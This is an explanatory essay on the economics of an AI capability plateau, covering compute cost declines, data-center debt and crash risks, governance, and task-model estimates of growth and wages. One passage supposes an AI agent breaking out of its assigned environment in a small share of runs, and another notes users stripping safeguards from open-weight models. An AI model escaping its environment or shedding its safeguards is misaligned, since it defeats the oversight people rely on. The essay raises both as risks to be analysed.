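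Records of actual work are a better guide to what employers can expect. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI completes much shorter tasks there than the popular forecasts imply. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that AI could complete at OpenAI with 80 percent success grew far more slowly than METR's trend would predict. It still grew, so this is not a plateau, but Naam finds that the gap between real work and the forecasts is widening. If that continued, progress on employers' own tasks could slow to almost nothing while AI kept setting records in mathematics and programming.

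## What would continue if frontier capability stopped rising

Even if the records also stopped, and no AI system ever did harder work than the best ones can do in December 2026, the work they can already do would still get cheaper. Genewein and colleagues call this prospect *cognitive industrialization*. Much mental work would become a commodity that buyers could get cheaply from many interchangeable suppliers, as cloth did once factories made it.

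### From a billion dollars to a thousand

Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed workload falls at least fourfold a year. If it fell exactly fourfold, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $244,000 after six years, $15,000 after eight and $954 after ten. Eventually almost anyone could spend a few dollars on a run like the one that produced the Navier–Stokes proof, or the one in which AI found nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system and drafted repairs for them. Genewein and colleagues think some version of this is highly plausible even if the trends last only five more years, by which time the billion-dollar task would cost about $1 million.

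Most of the fourfold fall comes from better algorithms. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) measured their effect by combining prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with the amount of text each model read and wrote during science, mathematics and programming tests. It included only models that no earlier model beat on both price and score. The price of reaching a given score fell five- to tenfold a year.

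To separate the effect of better algorithms from that of competition, the study looked at *open-weight* models, whose weights anyone can download. Any company can sell access to such a model, so its price should stay close to the cost of running it. After allowing for cheaper hardware, the study still found a price drop of about threefold a year.

That figure is very uncertain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) estimates it at 3.22-fold a year for graduate-level science questions, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 1.54 to 6.75. It estimates the gain from hardware at about 1.3-fold a year. At the low end of the interval, the total fall in cost is only 1.54 × 1.3 = 2.0-fold a year. The table shows what a billion-dollar task would cost at different rates.

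| Yearly fall in cost | After 6 years | After 8 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourfold (Genewein and colleagues) | $244,000 | $15,000 | $954 |
| Twofold (low end of the interval) | $15.6 million | $3.9 million | $977,000 |
| 1.5-fold (better chips only) | $88 million | $39 million | $17 million |

In the middle row, a large company could afford the task after ten years but a household could not.

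### Why prices and costs differ

Prices have fallen faster than the rate Genewein and colleagues estimate for costs. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that prices were falling 13-fold a year. An earlier Epoch AI estimate ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold, depending on the score a model had to reach.

Some of the causes of these price cuts cannot last. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) attributes a thousandfold fall between late 2021 and late 2024 to six causes: better chips, less precise arithmetic, better software, smaller models that match larger ones, better training, and competition. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts the memory it needs to a quarter, but developers cannot keep removing bits indefinitely. Competition can likewise remove a profit margin only once. If a company charges $10 for work that costs it $4, a rival can force the price down by 60 percent, but after that the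 price can fall only as fast as the cost.

A price can also be too low to last. *The Unsustainable Subsidy* (Tunguz, 2026) finds that OpenAI seems to have subsidized its flagship model for a while before raising the price again.

The best models have hardly become cheaper. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) finds that the price of a given amount of text halves every 1.1 years for the cheapest models and every 1.55 years for mid-priced ones, but shows almost no trend for flagships. One reason is that each new flagship does more than the last and often reasons at greater length. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running frontier models rose 3- to 18-fold a year. If capability plateaued, this rise could stop, and today's flagship would get cheaper like any other fixed model.

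Prices might not keep falling at the same rate, though. Gundlach and colleagues also grouped models by their scores on the science questions. The price of the highest scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. This suggests that savings come quickly when an ability is new and slow down later, perhaps because developers have already made the easy improvements. On a plateau, every ability would eventually be an old one. If prices fell 1.7-fold a year, the billion-dollar task would still cost about $5 million after ten years. I therefore trust the six-year figure more than the ten-year one.

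### What people could still improve

People could also get more out of a model that never changed. GPT-6 Astra, for example, did much better at the ARC-AGI-3 games when testers let it keep its reasoning between moves. A better interface can help as much. Many DALL-E 2 users could not write good descriptions, and a program that asked them a few questions first might have helped.

Larger gains may come from reorganizing work around AI. The 500,000-line program that AI converted to another language was Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026) reports that the job took 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude. This kind of conversion suits AI agents because the old program shows what the new one should do, so a computer can check much of the result. Most offices have no such check, and would have to write down what counts as a correct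 invoice or a safe staff schedule before they could hand over as much work to AI. They would also have to change the steps around the AI, because drafting a contract in five minutes saves little time if a manager then takes a week to approve it.

Organizations need time to put even a finished model to use. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview could find software flaws by itself, and partner organizations were already using it to do so. In June, 21 notable organizations disclosed about 1,500 serious flaws, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before the model's release, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

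Developers could also train a general model further for one field. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* includes scenarios in which general progress levels off and narrower systems for particular applications take its place. A model trained on a hospital's own scans might read them better than any general model, so capability could still rise slowly in some fields during a plateau.

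None of this would necessarily cure the faults that Hong found at Epoch AI, such as the models' preference for their own output.

### What could absorb the savings

Whatever stopped capability from rising might also stop costs from falling, since better chips and algorithms both depend on continued investment. Prices might still drop sharply for a few years. Companies that had already paid for their chips would earn more by renting them out cheaply than by leaving them idle, as long as the rent covered electricity and upkeep. Once those chips wore out, customers would have to pay enough to replace them.

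Genewein and colleagues also warn that much valuable work may need the most expensive models. Claude Fable costs $50 per million output tokens (pieces of text), ten times as much as the weaker Haiku 4.5, according to *Commodifying thinking*. A law firm that needs Fable to find an obscure precedent gains nothing from Haiku's low price. During a plateau, this problem should ease as work of Fable's quality gets cheaper, except where people compete. A firm that wants better arguments than its opponent may put its savings into more computing.

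Computer security is the clearest case of savings from cheaper AI being used up. If searching a program for flaws becomes four times cheaper, attackers with the same budget can search four times as thoroughly. A bank then has to search just as thoroughly, so it spends as much as before and may be no safer. AI companies could also use up the savings on research and simulations. For similar reasons, *Photons = Tokens* cautions that making AI more efficient may not reduce its total energy use.

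### Investors who bet on progress

Falling prices help customers but could ruin some of the companies that built the data centers. By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, according to a Bloomberg count that The Next Web reported. The total includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI.

Many of these payments will stay the same however little AI work sells for. If the price of a task falls fourfold a year, customers must buy four times as much each year to keep revenue level, or 64 times as much after three years. While models are improving, a company can avoid relying on volume by selling a better model at a higher price, but it would lose that option on a plateau. Demand might grow fast enough, since most firms have barely begun to use AI agents, but Epoch AI estimates that the computing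 capacity under construction could run more agents than the United States has workers. Martens (2024) calculated that AI would have to raise productivity in advanced economies by 3 percent a year to sustain the growth in model costs until 2030.

Companies are borrowing heavily to build data centers. Milliken and Seers, in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, report that the largest data-center companies were on course to issue more than $305 billion of debt in 2026. World Journal's *英國央行：AI舉債暴增 金融風險升溫* reports that this is more than twice the previous year's amount and about 8 percent of all investment-grade corporate bond issuance. Much of the risk does not appear as debt on company accounts. According to Mint's *AI stocks face correction risk as US Fed flags Big Tech debt* (2026), seven technology companies had over $2 trillion in guarantees and contract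 commitments by the second quarter, and nearly $1 trillion in leases that had yet to begin. The largest American banks had close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data-center developers, related financing and utilities.

Chipmakers also fund some of the demand for their own chips. A chipmaker may invest in a small AI company, which spends the money on the chipmaker's products. Martin's *Is the AI stock bubble finally bursting?* cites a finding by the Bank for International Settlements that more than half of the investment in AI firms comes from other AI firms. If one of them failed, the others would lose customers and investors at once.

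AI shares fell steeply in November 2026, although AI capability had not plateaued. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) reports that investors feared the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data-center construction, and that UBS analysts estimated pauses could put about 30 percent of the American capacity expected in 2028 at risk. Mint's *If AI boom turns into a total bust* (2026) reports that the Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, lost more than $4 trillion in a week. By November 25, an index of chipmakers had dropped more than 43 percent from its June record (CNA's *AI stock rout deepens but damage is limited by afternoon bounce*). Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in the same month, so a slump in AI shares is poor evidence that the technology has stalled.

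In July, the Bank of England modeled a deeper market fall in which investors changed their minds about AI companies' productivity and profits. In this scenario, British GDP fell by 2.2 percent. Antena 3's *Prăbușirea companiilor AI ar putea declanșa recesiunea globală* reports that about 36 percent of the damage came through share prices and about half through bond markets. Investors who lose money on shares may have to sell other assets, such as bonds, to repay loans, which can raise borrowing costs for governments and for firms unrelated to AI. An Oxford academic argues in The Korea Times' *From AI boom to economic bust* that a crash is certain and will hit households' retirement savings and consumer confidence.

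It seems unjustified to be certain that a plateau would cause a crash. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* for November 2026 found only limited spillovers from the recent falls, though it warned that complex and circular financing makes trouble more likely to spread. A plateau is also only one possible trigger. The European Central Bank thinks competition from cheaper models could undermine AI companies' valuations, according to The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026). The cheap, interchangeable AI that Genewein and colleagues describe could therefore cause a crash by itself.

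### What the railway and internet crashes left behind

Investors can lose money on a technology that works and that people keep using. British railway shares lost more than half of their value between 1845 and 1850, while the length of railway in use more than doubled. The Nasdaq fell by more than three quarters between 2000 and 2002, but the number of internet users kept growing. Martin argues that AI plainly works and could still crash the markets.

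AI chips wear out or become too expensive to run within several years, although the buildings and power connections last longer. Railway lines and optical fiber, by contrast, stay useful for decades, so later companies could buy them cheaply and build businesses on them. A crash that stopped new orders for AI chips could leave the world with fewer working ones in 2035 than in 2028.

Existing models would remain available. A trained model is a file, which does not wear out and costs almost nothing to copy. If a company went bankrupt, its creditors would have good reason to sell its best model to someone who could run it. Nobody could take back an open-weight model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

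### How rivals would catch up

Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that open-weight models trail the best private ones by a few months to a year. In November 2025, open-weight models already offered the best value at low and middle prices, while private models had the highest scores. Leads at the top have also become shorter. GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index of capabilities for about a year after its release in March 2023, and no model since has led for as long. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that the gap between the best American and Chinese models has almost closed, and that companies increasingly compete on cost, reliability and usefulness.

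If the leading developers stopped advancing, a developer one year behind could catch up in about a year, depending on what had stopped the leaders. If the leaders lacked an idea, followers could keep copying methods that worked until they reached the same point. If the leaders had run out of money, followers might have to stop sooner, because a company that gives its model away has even more trouble paying for the next one.

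Once several models were equally good, customers could switch between them, and a laboratory could no longer charge extra for being ahead. It might still profit from a reputation for reliability, or from software that customers had built their work around. Smaller countries would gain, since they could run a model as good as anyone's on their own computers without asking a foreign company for access.

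### How much time governments would gain

A plateau would delay new dangerous abilities, but existing ones would keep getting cheaper to use. If computing costs fell fourfold a year, a cyberattack that needs $1 million of computing today would need about $1,000 of it in five years. Institutions often take longer than that to replace their defenses. Under current guidance, banks have until the end of 2031 to protect high-priority systems against future quantum computers, which could break today's encryption, and until the end of 2035 to protect the rest. If defenses against AI took as long, the cost of an attack could fall a thousandfold before the first deadline and more than 200,000-fold before the second.

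Governments could still use the time to improve testing and regulation. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, wants countries, including China, to cooperate on testing AI models before and after release. At present, a new model often arrives before anyone fully understands the last one. On a plateau, a test or safeguard would stay useful for years, and inspectors could learn from accidents involving systems that were still in use. Legislators could write rules for abilities they had already seen. But nobody would know how long the plateau would last, and a government that waited for certainty before acting might waste most of the time.

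Rules for private models would also cover less and less of the most capable AI. A company can block dangerous requests to a model on its own computers and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. According to World Journal, the Bank of England warns that users can more easily disable the safeguards on open-weight models. If those models caught up, anyone could download an AI as capable as the best and remove its safeguards. The Centre for Future Generations values open-weight models because they prevent a few companies from holding all the power, but argues that they require strong defenses against misuse.

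Accidents could become more common as people used AI more, even if the systems became no less safe. Suppose an agent breaks out of its assigned environment once in every 100,000 runs. At a million runs a day, that happens ten times a day, and at a billion runs, 10,000 times. To keep the number of accidents steady, developers would have to reduce the accident rate as fast as use grew. Some accidents would involve many systems at once. The US Federal Reserve warns that traders who use similar AI models may buy or sell together, which could turn an ordinary fall in prices into a much larger one.

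## How much output partial automation can add

Cheap AI makes people richer only through the work it does, and there is a lot of work that AI at its present level cannot do. Economists estimate the gain with a *task model*, which treats every job as a bundle of tasks. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* uses a nurse as an example. AI cannot bathe a patient, so that task stays the same. AI can *augment* the task of writing discharge instructions by helping the nurse with it, and it might *automate* the recording of vital signs by doing it without any help. It may also create a task, such as checking how well an AI system decides which patients need care first.

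Adding up such tasks across a country gives an estimate of how much output AI could add. The estimate depends on how much of the work AI affects, how much time it saves, and how badly people need the work AI cannot do.

### How bottleneck tasks limit output

Suppose the staff of a building permit office spend half their time checking plans and half visiting sites, and every permit needs both. AI then makes plan checking ten times as fast. If the plan checkers can't visit sites, the office issues no more permits than before, because applicants still wait for site visits. If they can, each permit takes 0.5 + 0.5/10 = 0.55 times as much work as before, so the same staff can issue 1/0.55 ≈ 1.82 times as many.

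In general, let *s* be the share of working time that goes to tasks AI can speed up, and let *k* be how many times faster those tasks become. If the economy needs tasks in fixed proportions and workers can move between them, AI multiplies output by

1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

Computer engineers call this formula Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program will run if they speed up one part of it. As *k* grows, *s*/*k* shrinks toward zero and the result approaches 1/(1 − *s*).

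| Share of work AI speeds up (*s*) | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Unlimited speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 50 percent | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 90 percent | 5.26 | 9.17 | 10 |
| 99 percent | 9.17 | 50.3 | 100 |

If AI makes half of the work 10 times faster, making that half 100 times faster instead adds only 9 percent to output. Extending the tenfold speedup to 90 percent of the work nearly triples output. On a plateau, most of the remaining gain would therefore have to come from people using AI for more of the work it could already do.

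### What easier substitution changes

The economy rarely needs tasks in strictly fixed proportions. If plan checks became almost free, the permit office could check plans more thoroughly and visit fewer sites. Economists measure this flexibility by the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. When one task becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to another, people use about σ percent more of it relative to the other. Fixed proportions correspond to a σ of 0. For other values, AI multiplies output by

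((1 − *s*) + *s* × *k*^(σ−1))^(1/(σ−1))

and when σ is exactly 1, by *k*^*s*. The table gives the results when AI speeds up half of the work.

| Elasticity (σ) | 10 times faster | Unlimited speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2.31 | 4 |
| 1 | 3.16 | No limit |
| 2 | 5.5 | No limit |

If σ is below 1, the tasks AI cannot do put a ceiling on output. At 1 or above there is no ceiling, because more of the work AI does can substitute for those tasks. Two economists who agree on every fact about AI could therefore still disagree about whether automating half the economy can raise output without limit, if their estimates of σ differ.

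The gain depends heavily on σ, as an example from The Korea Times shows. An Oxford academic writes there that AI might double productivity in manufacturing, law and banking, which the article puts at roughly 20 percent of the American and British economies, but that total output would rise by only 20 percent. The article treats this figure as a reason for doubt, but it is on the generous side. In fixed proportions, output rises by a factor of 1/(0.8 + 0.1) = 1.11, or 11 percent. It rises by 20 percent only if σ is 2, meaning that people readily replace other things with cheap legal advice and banking.

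### Acemoglu's low estimate

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made the best-known low estimate. He predicted a "nontrivial, but modest" effect on GDP over ten years, according to Walsh's *A new look at the economics of AI*.

Under Hulten's theorem, a cost saving on one task raises the productivity of the whole economy by roughly the saving times the task's share of GDP. If AI cut costs by 13 percent on tasks that make up 5 percent of GDP, productivity would rise by 0.65 percent. Acemoglu used this method, taking the savings from experiments with the AI of the time. According to Klement, in *AI gets the ice bucket challenge*, the result was a gain of 0.66 percent over the whole decade. Acemoglu (2024) contrasted this view with forecasts from Goldman Sachs, which expected AI to add 7 percent to global GDP over ten years, and the McKinsey Global Institute,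 which thought it could add 3 to 4 percentage points to annual growth until 2040.

Other economists soon got much higher estimates with a similar method. Jones and Tonetti (2026) report in *Past Automation and Future A.I* that Acemoglu estimated less than 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year, while Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who questioned some of the inputs, estimated 0.7 points.

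The inputs are out of date, because experiments from before 2024 mostly measured how much time a chatbot saved a person, and AI agents now finish some jobs that would take a person days. The method is less dated, but it is accurate only for small savings. If σ is below 1, a task's share of spending shrinks as the task gets cheaper, so each further saving raises output by less than the theorem implies.

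### Weak links

Stanford economist Charles Jones calls bottleneck tasks *weak links*. In *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026), published in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, he points out that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had available in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times as productive. The computer calculates almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which calculations are worth doing.

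Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) summarizes an example from Jones in which AI replaces all cognitive labor, cognitive labor makes up half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by 19 percent. The task model gives this figure if σ is 0.2 and displaced workers do not move to other tasks. If they did move, output could double even if tasks had to be combined in fixed proportions. How easily displaced workers can change occupations may therefore matter more than how good AI gets at their old jobs.

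Jones thinks it is distinctly possible that growth will exceed the 2 percent a year that the United States has averaged for 150 years, but only after machines take over the vast majority of the weak links. The dangers could come sooner, because an attacker can do great damage by breaking one link. An AI that was superhuman only at programming could help someone cripple the financial system long before AI made everyone rich.

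Jones and Christopher Tonetti, also at Stanford, have tested the idea on American history since 1950. A firm automates a task when a machine can do it as cheaply as a worker, so the switch saves nothing at first. The gain comes later, because the machine keeps improving faster than people do, by at least 3 percentage points a year. Jones and Tonetti calculated that if firms had automated no new tasks after 1950, while existing machines kept improving at the same pace, private businesses would have lost 87 percent of their productivity growth up to 2023.

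A long plateau would eventually resemble that calculation. Firms have automated only a small part of what AI can already do and could keep automating for years. Once they had caught up, further price cuts would add little to output. The figure of 87 percent is uncertain because Jones and Tonetti relied on ChatGPT to identify which tasks businesses had automated in each period, which they call a "heroic measurement".

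Jones and Tonetti's forecasts depend heavily on the pace of automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, growth explodes once machines take over the last weak links, and incomes in the model become infinite around 2060. In an earlier draft, output in 2040 was only 4 percent higher than it would have been without the acceleration, and Jones and Tonetti caution in the current version that the numbers may still change. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) objects that even the fast case, in which growth reaches 13 percent by 2040, is too slow. The blogger expects automation to come sooner than Jones is willing to imagine, and so expects growth of at least 30 percent by then.

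### When machines can do all the essential work

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Yale economist Pascual Restrepo examines what happens after the last bottleneck is automated. He distinguishes *bottleneck* work, which growth requires, from *supplementary* work, which need not increase for growth to continue. Bottleneck work includes producing food and energy and advancing science, while his possible examples of supplementary work include hospitality, crafts and literature. He assumes that computing power keeps growing and that, with enough of it, computers and the machines they control can do everything people do.

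Machines then do all of the bottleneck work, alone or alongside people. Leaving supplementary work aside, output becomes

*Y* = *A* × (*Q* + *H*)

Here *Q* is the economy's computing power, *H* is the computing power it would take to replace all human workers, and *A* is the output per unit of computing power. Before this point, production needs both people and computers, so a shortage of people limits what computers can produce. Afterwards, their contributions add up. If *H* is 100 and *Q* grows from 100 to 1,000, output grows from 200*A* to 1,100*A*, and the human share of output falls from half to 9 percent. Eventually output grows as fast as computing power, and labor's share of income approaches zero.

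Wages do not approach zero, but they stop rising with the economy. If the computing and machinery to replace a roofer cost $40 an hour, employers will pay a roofer up to $40 but no more. Restrepo shows that workers as a group earn at least as much as they did before automation, since they could keep producing for one another in the old way. The proof fails if workers have to compete with machines for another scarce resource, such as land.

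Automation could reach this point gradually or in sudden steps. If computing power is scarce, firms automate gradually and people have time to change jobs. If computing power is plentiful but good algorithms are scarce, each new algorithm can automate a whole occupation at once, suddenly cutting the pay of workers who have no other tasks to move to.

Restrepo calls the necessary technology AGI, though it must also do physical work, which most definitions of AGI leave out. Machines that did every job only as well as a person would be enough, without superintelligence, so a plateau at that level would not stop growth.

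### Three scenarios for 2030

In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Anton Korinek, Jones and three colleagues (2026) model the American economy over a shorter period, up to the start of 2030. They assume that AI affects the tasks of workers in *cognitive* occupations (management, professional, sales and office work), who make up 62 percent of the workforce, but not those of other workers, such as builders and cooks. They set σ at 0.5, although published estimates range from below 1 to above it.

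A scenario consists mainly of five assumptions about AI, which fill the first rows of this table.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions for 2030** | | | |
| Share of all human work AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use AI for that work | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain when they do | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI's work that is fully automated | 50% | 75% | 90% |
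| New human tasks per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| **Results in 2030** | | | |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Labor's share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive wages, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
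| Other wages, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |

Without AI, the economy would grow by 2 percent a year, unemployment would be 3.8 percent, and labor would receive 60 percent of income.

In the substantial scenario, AI is used in 0.30 × 0.40 = 12 percent of human work. Multiplying this by labor's 60 percent share of income and by 0.45, the natural logarithm of 1.57 (a 57 percent gain), gives a rise in productivity of about 3 percent. GDP rises by more, 8.3 percent, because firms also buy more computers and other equipment in response.

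The three paths stay close together until the end of 2027. In the substantial scenario, labor's share of income then falls four percentage points in four years, almost as much as it fell in the four decades after 1980. Unemployment rises because employers shed cognitive workers faster than other occupations can absorb them. In the extreme scenario, one in five cognitive jobs disappears within four years. If pay adjusted immediately, unemployment among cognitive workers would be 2.6 percent, but their wages would be 42 percent lower than without AI. If pay adjusted very slowly, unemployment would reach 24 percent.

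In the extreme scenario, GDP rises by a third but workers' share of income falls by a quarter, so their total pay is about what it would have been without AI. Income from capital is 81 percent higher. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9 percent of GDP, roughly what Social Security and Medicare cost together, would restore cognitive workers' lost income and still leave everyone else much better off. They add that no government has made transfers of that size in response to a new technology.

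Mediocre AI can be worse for workers than excellent AI, because workers lose the whole wage for each automated task even when employers save only a little on it. Suppose AI is only as capable as in the substantial scenario, but firms replace people with it as often as in the extreme one, no new tasks appear, and investors are slow to supply capital. GDP still rises by 7.2 percent, but total labor income falls by an amount equal to 4.3 percent of GDP.

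### How much of this needs general intelligence

The modest and substantial scenarios fall well short of AGI. Since cognitive work makes up 62 percent of all work in the model, AI can affect about a third of cognitive work in the modest scenario and about half in the substantial one. In the extreme scenario it can affect 80 percent, which would satisfy definitions of AGI that require only "most" cognitive tasks. Anthropic thinks the extreme scenario would probably require AI that improves itself. None of the three scenarios includes capable robots, so none reaches the kind of AGI that Restrepo describes.

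The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of how much AI could still add to output after a plateau. Korinek and colleagues estimate that by mid-2026 AI affected 14 percent of American work, but that people used it in only a tenth of those cases. If the 14 percent never rose but people eventually used AI in every case, AI would take part in 14 percent of all work, slightly more than in the substantial scenario. With the productivity gain assumed in that scenario for 2026, the whole economy's productivity would rise by 0.6 × 0.14 × 0.35, or about 3 percent, almost the same as in the substantial scenario. This gain would take much longer than four years, and use would probably never reach 100 percent. But the 14 percent figure is conservative. It is based on how people used Anthropic's Claude in late 2025, so it leaves out abilities that AI has gained since and those that few people had tried.

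A plateau at today's level could thus deliver much of the substantial scenario's gain, but nothing like the extreme one's.

These numbers are all conditional on scenarios to which Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities. The scenarios leave out financial crises and the possibility that unemployed people spend less and so put others out of work. In the model, AI does not change the share of GDP that goes to research, so it speeds up research only by making the economy bigger. This adds just 0.6 percent to the stock of ideas by 2030 even in the extreme scenario, which more than one of the economists who reviewed a draft thought too low. Some reviewers considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment, and others thought the modest one understated effects that are already visible.

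Anthropic, which published the study, has an interest in people believing that AI will be very productive. Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?* reports that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund and World Bank in October that American GDP could reach $44 trillion by 2030. That figure is from the extreme scenario, and Clark conceded that it sounded far-fetched.

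### The case against double-digit growth

Some people in the AI industry expect even more. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has suggested growth of 10 to 15 percent a year, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote of 30 percent or more. The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas disagree in an essay that OODA Loop summarizes in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* They consider double-digit growth in advanced economies extremely unlikely over the next 10 to 15 years, and expect around 4 to 5 percent even with an explosion in what AI can do.

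Many forecasters agree with them. In *How fast is AI going to develop?*, Klement describes a survey by Ezra Karger and colleagues, who asked economists, AI specialists, members of the public and superforecasters what would happen to the economy if AI made rapid progress by 2030. Only people from the AI industry expected growth above 4 percent a year.

History gives some reason for caution. Harford (2025), in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?*, notes that an economist at the end of the 1960s could have pointed to cheaper travel, better finance and the coming internet as reasons to expect growth to double. American growth slumped instead. Double-digit growth has happened before, as a participant in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection* points out, but in countries that were catching up with richer ones. Those countries could copy technologies and factories from elsewhere, which an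 economy at the frontier cannot do.

### The case for it

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) argue that AI that can broadly replace workers could make the economy grow about ten times as fast. Today a country can build more machines, but it cannot quickly produce more people to work with them, so each extra machine adds less than the last. If AI can do the workers' jobs, higher output can pay for more AI workers as well as more machines, which together raise output further.

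Faster, Please! gives two conditions for its model to produce growth of more than 30 percent a year. An AI system must do one person's work for less than $15,000 a year, and the country must invest at least a fifth of its output. The United States produces about $30 trillion a year, and a fifth of that would pay for 400 million such systems for a year, more than twice the present workforce. The estimate depends on $15,000 buying a complete replacement for a person, including at the tasks AI now fails.

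Ideas could add a second feedback loop. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* argues that before about 1880, more ideas led to more output and more people, who had more ideas, so growth sped up. AIs that do research could take the place of the extra people.

Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* suggests that growth could become very fast while people still did most of the work. In a model called GATE, growth exceeds 20 percent a year once AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks, and exceeds 30 percent once AI has automated 50 to 70 percent. The bottleneck formula doesn't rule out such fast growth, because it limits how much output can rise but not how quickly. Under the formula, output can rise by at most 43 percent when AI does 30 percent of the work in fixed proportions. If that increase arrived within two years, the economy would grow by 20 percent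 in each of them and then slow down again.

### Where the two sides part

Part of the dispute is therefore about how long fast growth would last. Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario has growth of 15 percent in a single year, while Moll and Imas forecast growth over a decade or more. Suppose AI did all cognitive work at unlimited speed, every displaced worker moved to physical work, and the economy needed cognitive and physical work in fixed proportions. Output would rise by a factor of 1/(1 − 0.62), or about 2.6, which is enough for only about ten years of growth at 10 percent. Sustaining that rate for longer would require robots, easier substitution between the two kinds of work, or a stream of new ideas.

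The models also differ on investment. Restrepo takes the growth of computing power as given, so output grows steadily and never explodes, even when AI does all the science. Erdil and Besiroglu let the economy spend its gains on more AI workers, so growth produces further growth. A country that doubled its output each year would also have to double its power stations, mines and chip factories, or find ways to do without them. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* notes that producing 30 times as much GDP with the resources we use now would take more of them than the world has.

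Economists and AI optimists also have different kinds of AI in mind. A model that assumes AI fully replaces people is a poor guide to the effects of AI that can do only half of office work. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks. For a plateau short of general intelligence, the economists have the better case, because by definition there would still be some tasks AI couldn't do. If AI and robots could do every task, the disagreement would shift to how fast people could build them.

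"Transforming the economy" means something different at each of these growth rates.

| Yearly growth | Who expects it, or when | Time to double | Size after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | United States without AI | 35 years | 1.2 times |
| 4.5% | Moll and Imas, if AI's abilities explode | 16 years | 1.6 times |
| 15% | Extreme scenario, if its 2030 rate lasted | 5 years | 4 times |
| 30% | Erdil and Besiroglu's conditions | 2.6 years | 14 times |

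The 0.66 percent gain that Acemoglu estimates would be worth about $200 billion a year to the United States, or some $600 per person. That is too small to be transformative, and most people would never notice that AI was the cause. With annual growth of 4 to 5 percent, the country would match the best years of the 1990s boom every year. Governments would find it much easier to pay for pensions and health care, but daily life would still change at a familiar pace. With 15 percent growth, the economy would double in about five years. With 30 percent growth, a power station that took five years to build would open in an economy almost four times as large as when construction began.

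GDP would also miss some of what AI changed. It does not count the value of a free answer to a medical question or of no longer having to work through a tax form. It does not show who gets the money either. A cognitive worker with no savings could end up poorer in the extreme scenario, even though the economy would be a third larger than it would otherwise have been.

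## What AI short of general intelligence is changing in work and daily life

Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 Americans used AI in only a tenth of the work it could already affect. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who argue that AGI is not a milestone, would expect such a gap. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity, which took decades to transform the economy.

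*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* predicts that AI's effects will be slow even if its capabilities keep improving quickly, and describes it as strange that disappointment with GPT-5 won this view new supporters. If the view is right about the cause of the delay, today's systems could go on changing work and daily life long into a plateau.

### Why use lags behind capability

In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a July lecture to machine-learning researchers in Seoul, Narayanan divides AI's development and adoption into four stages. Developers improve a model's abilities. Companies build products on it, such as the coding agents that programmers use. People try the products and learn what they are good for. Finally, organizations and laws adapt. Narayanan expects the last stage to take decades and thinks it has not really started, even in software, which adopted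 AI early.

Unreliable systems are hard to use for long jobs because small errors add up. If a job has 20 steps that must all be right, an agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will finish 82 percent of such jobs without a mistake. At 95 percent per step, it will finish only 36 percent without a mistake. The employer cannot tell which jobs went wrong without checking, so someone has to check them all.

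AI could become more reliable through use. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan argues that AI has finished learning from the internet and now has to learn by doing, as self-driving cars did over decades. Employers who wait for AI to become reliable before using it may therefore slow its improvement.

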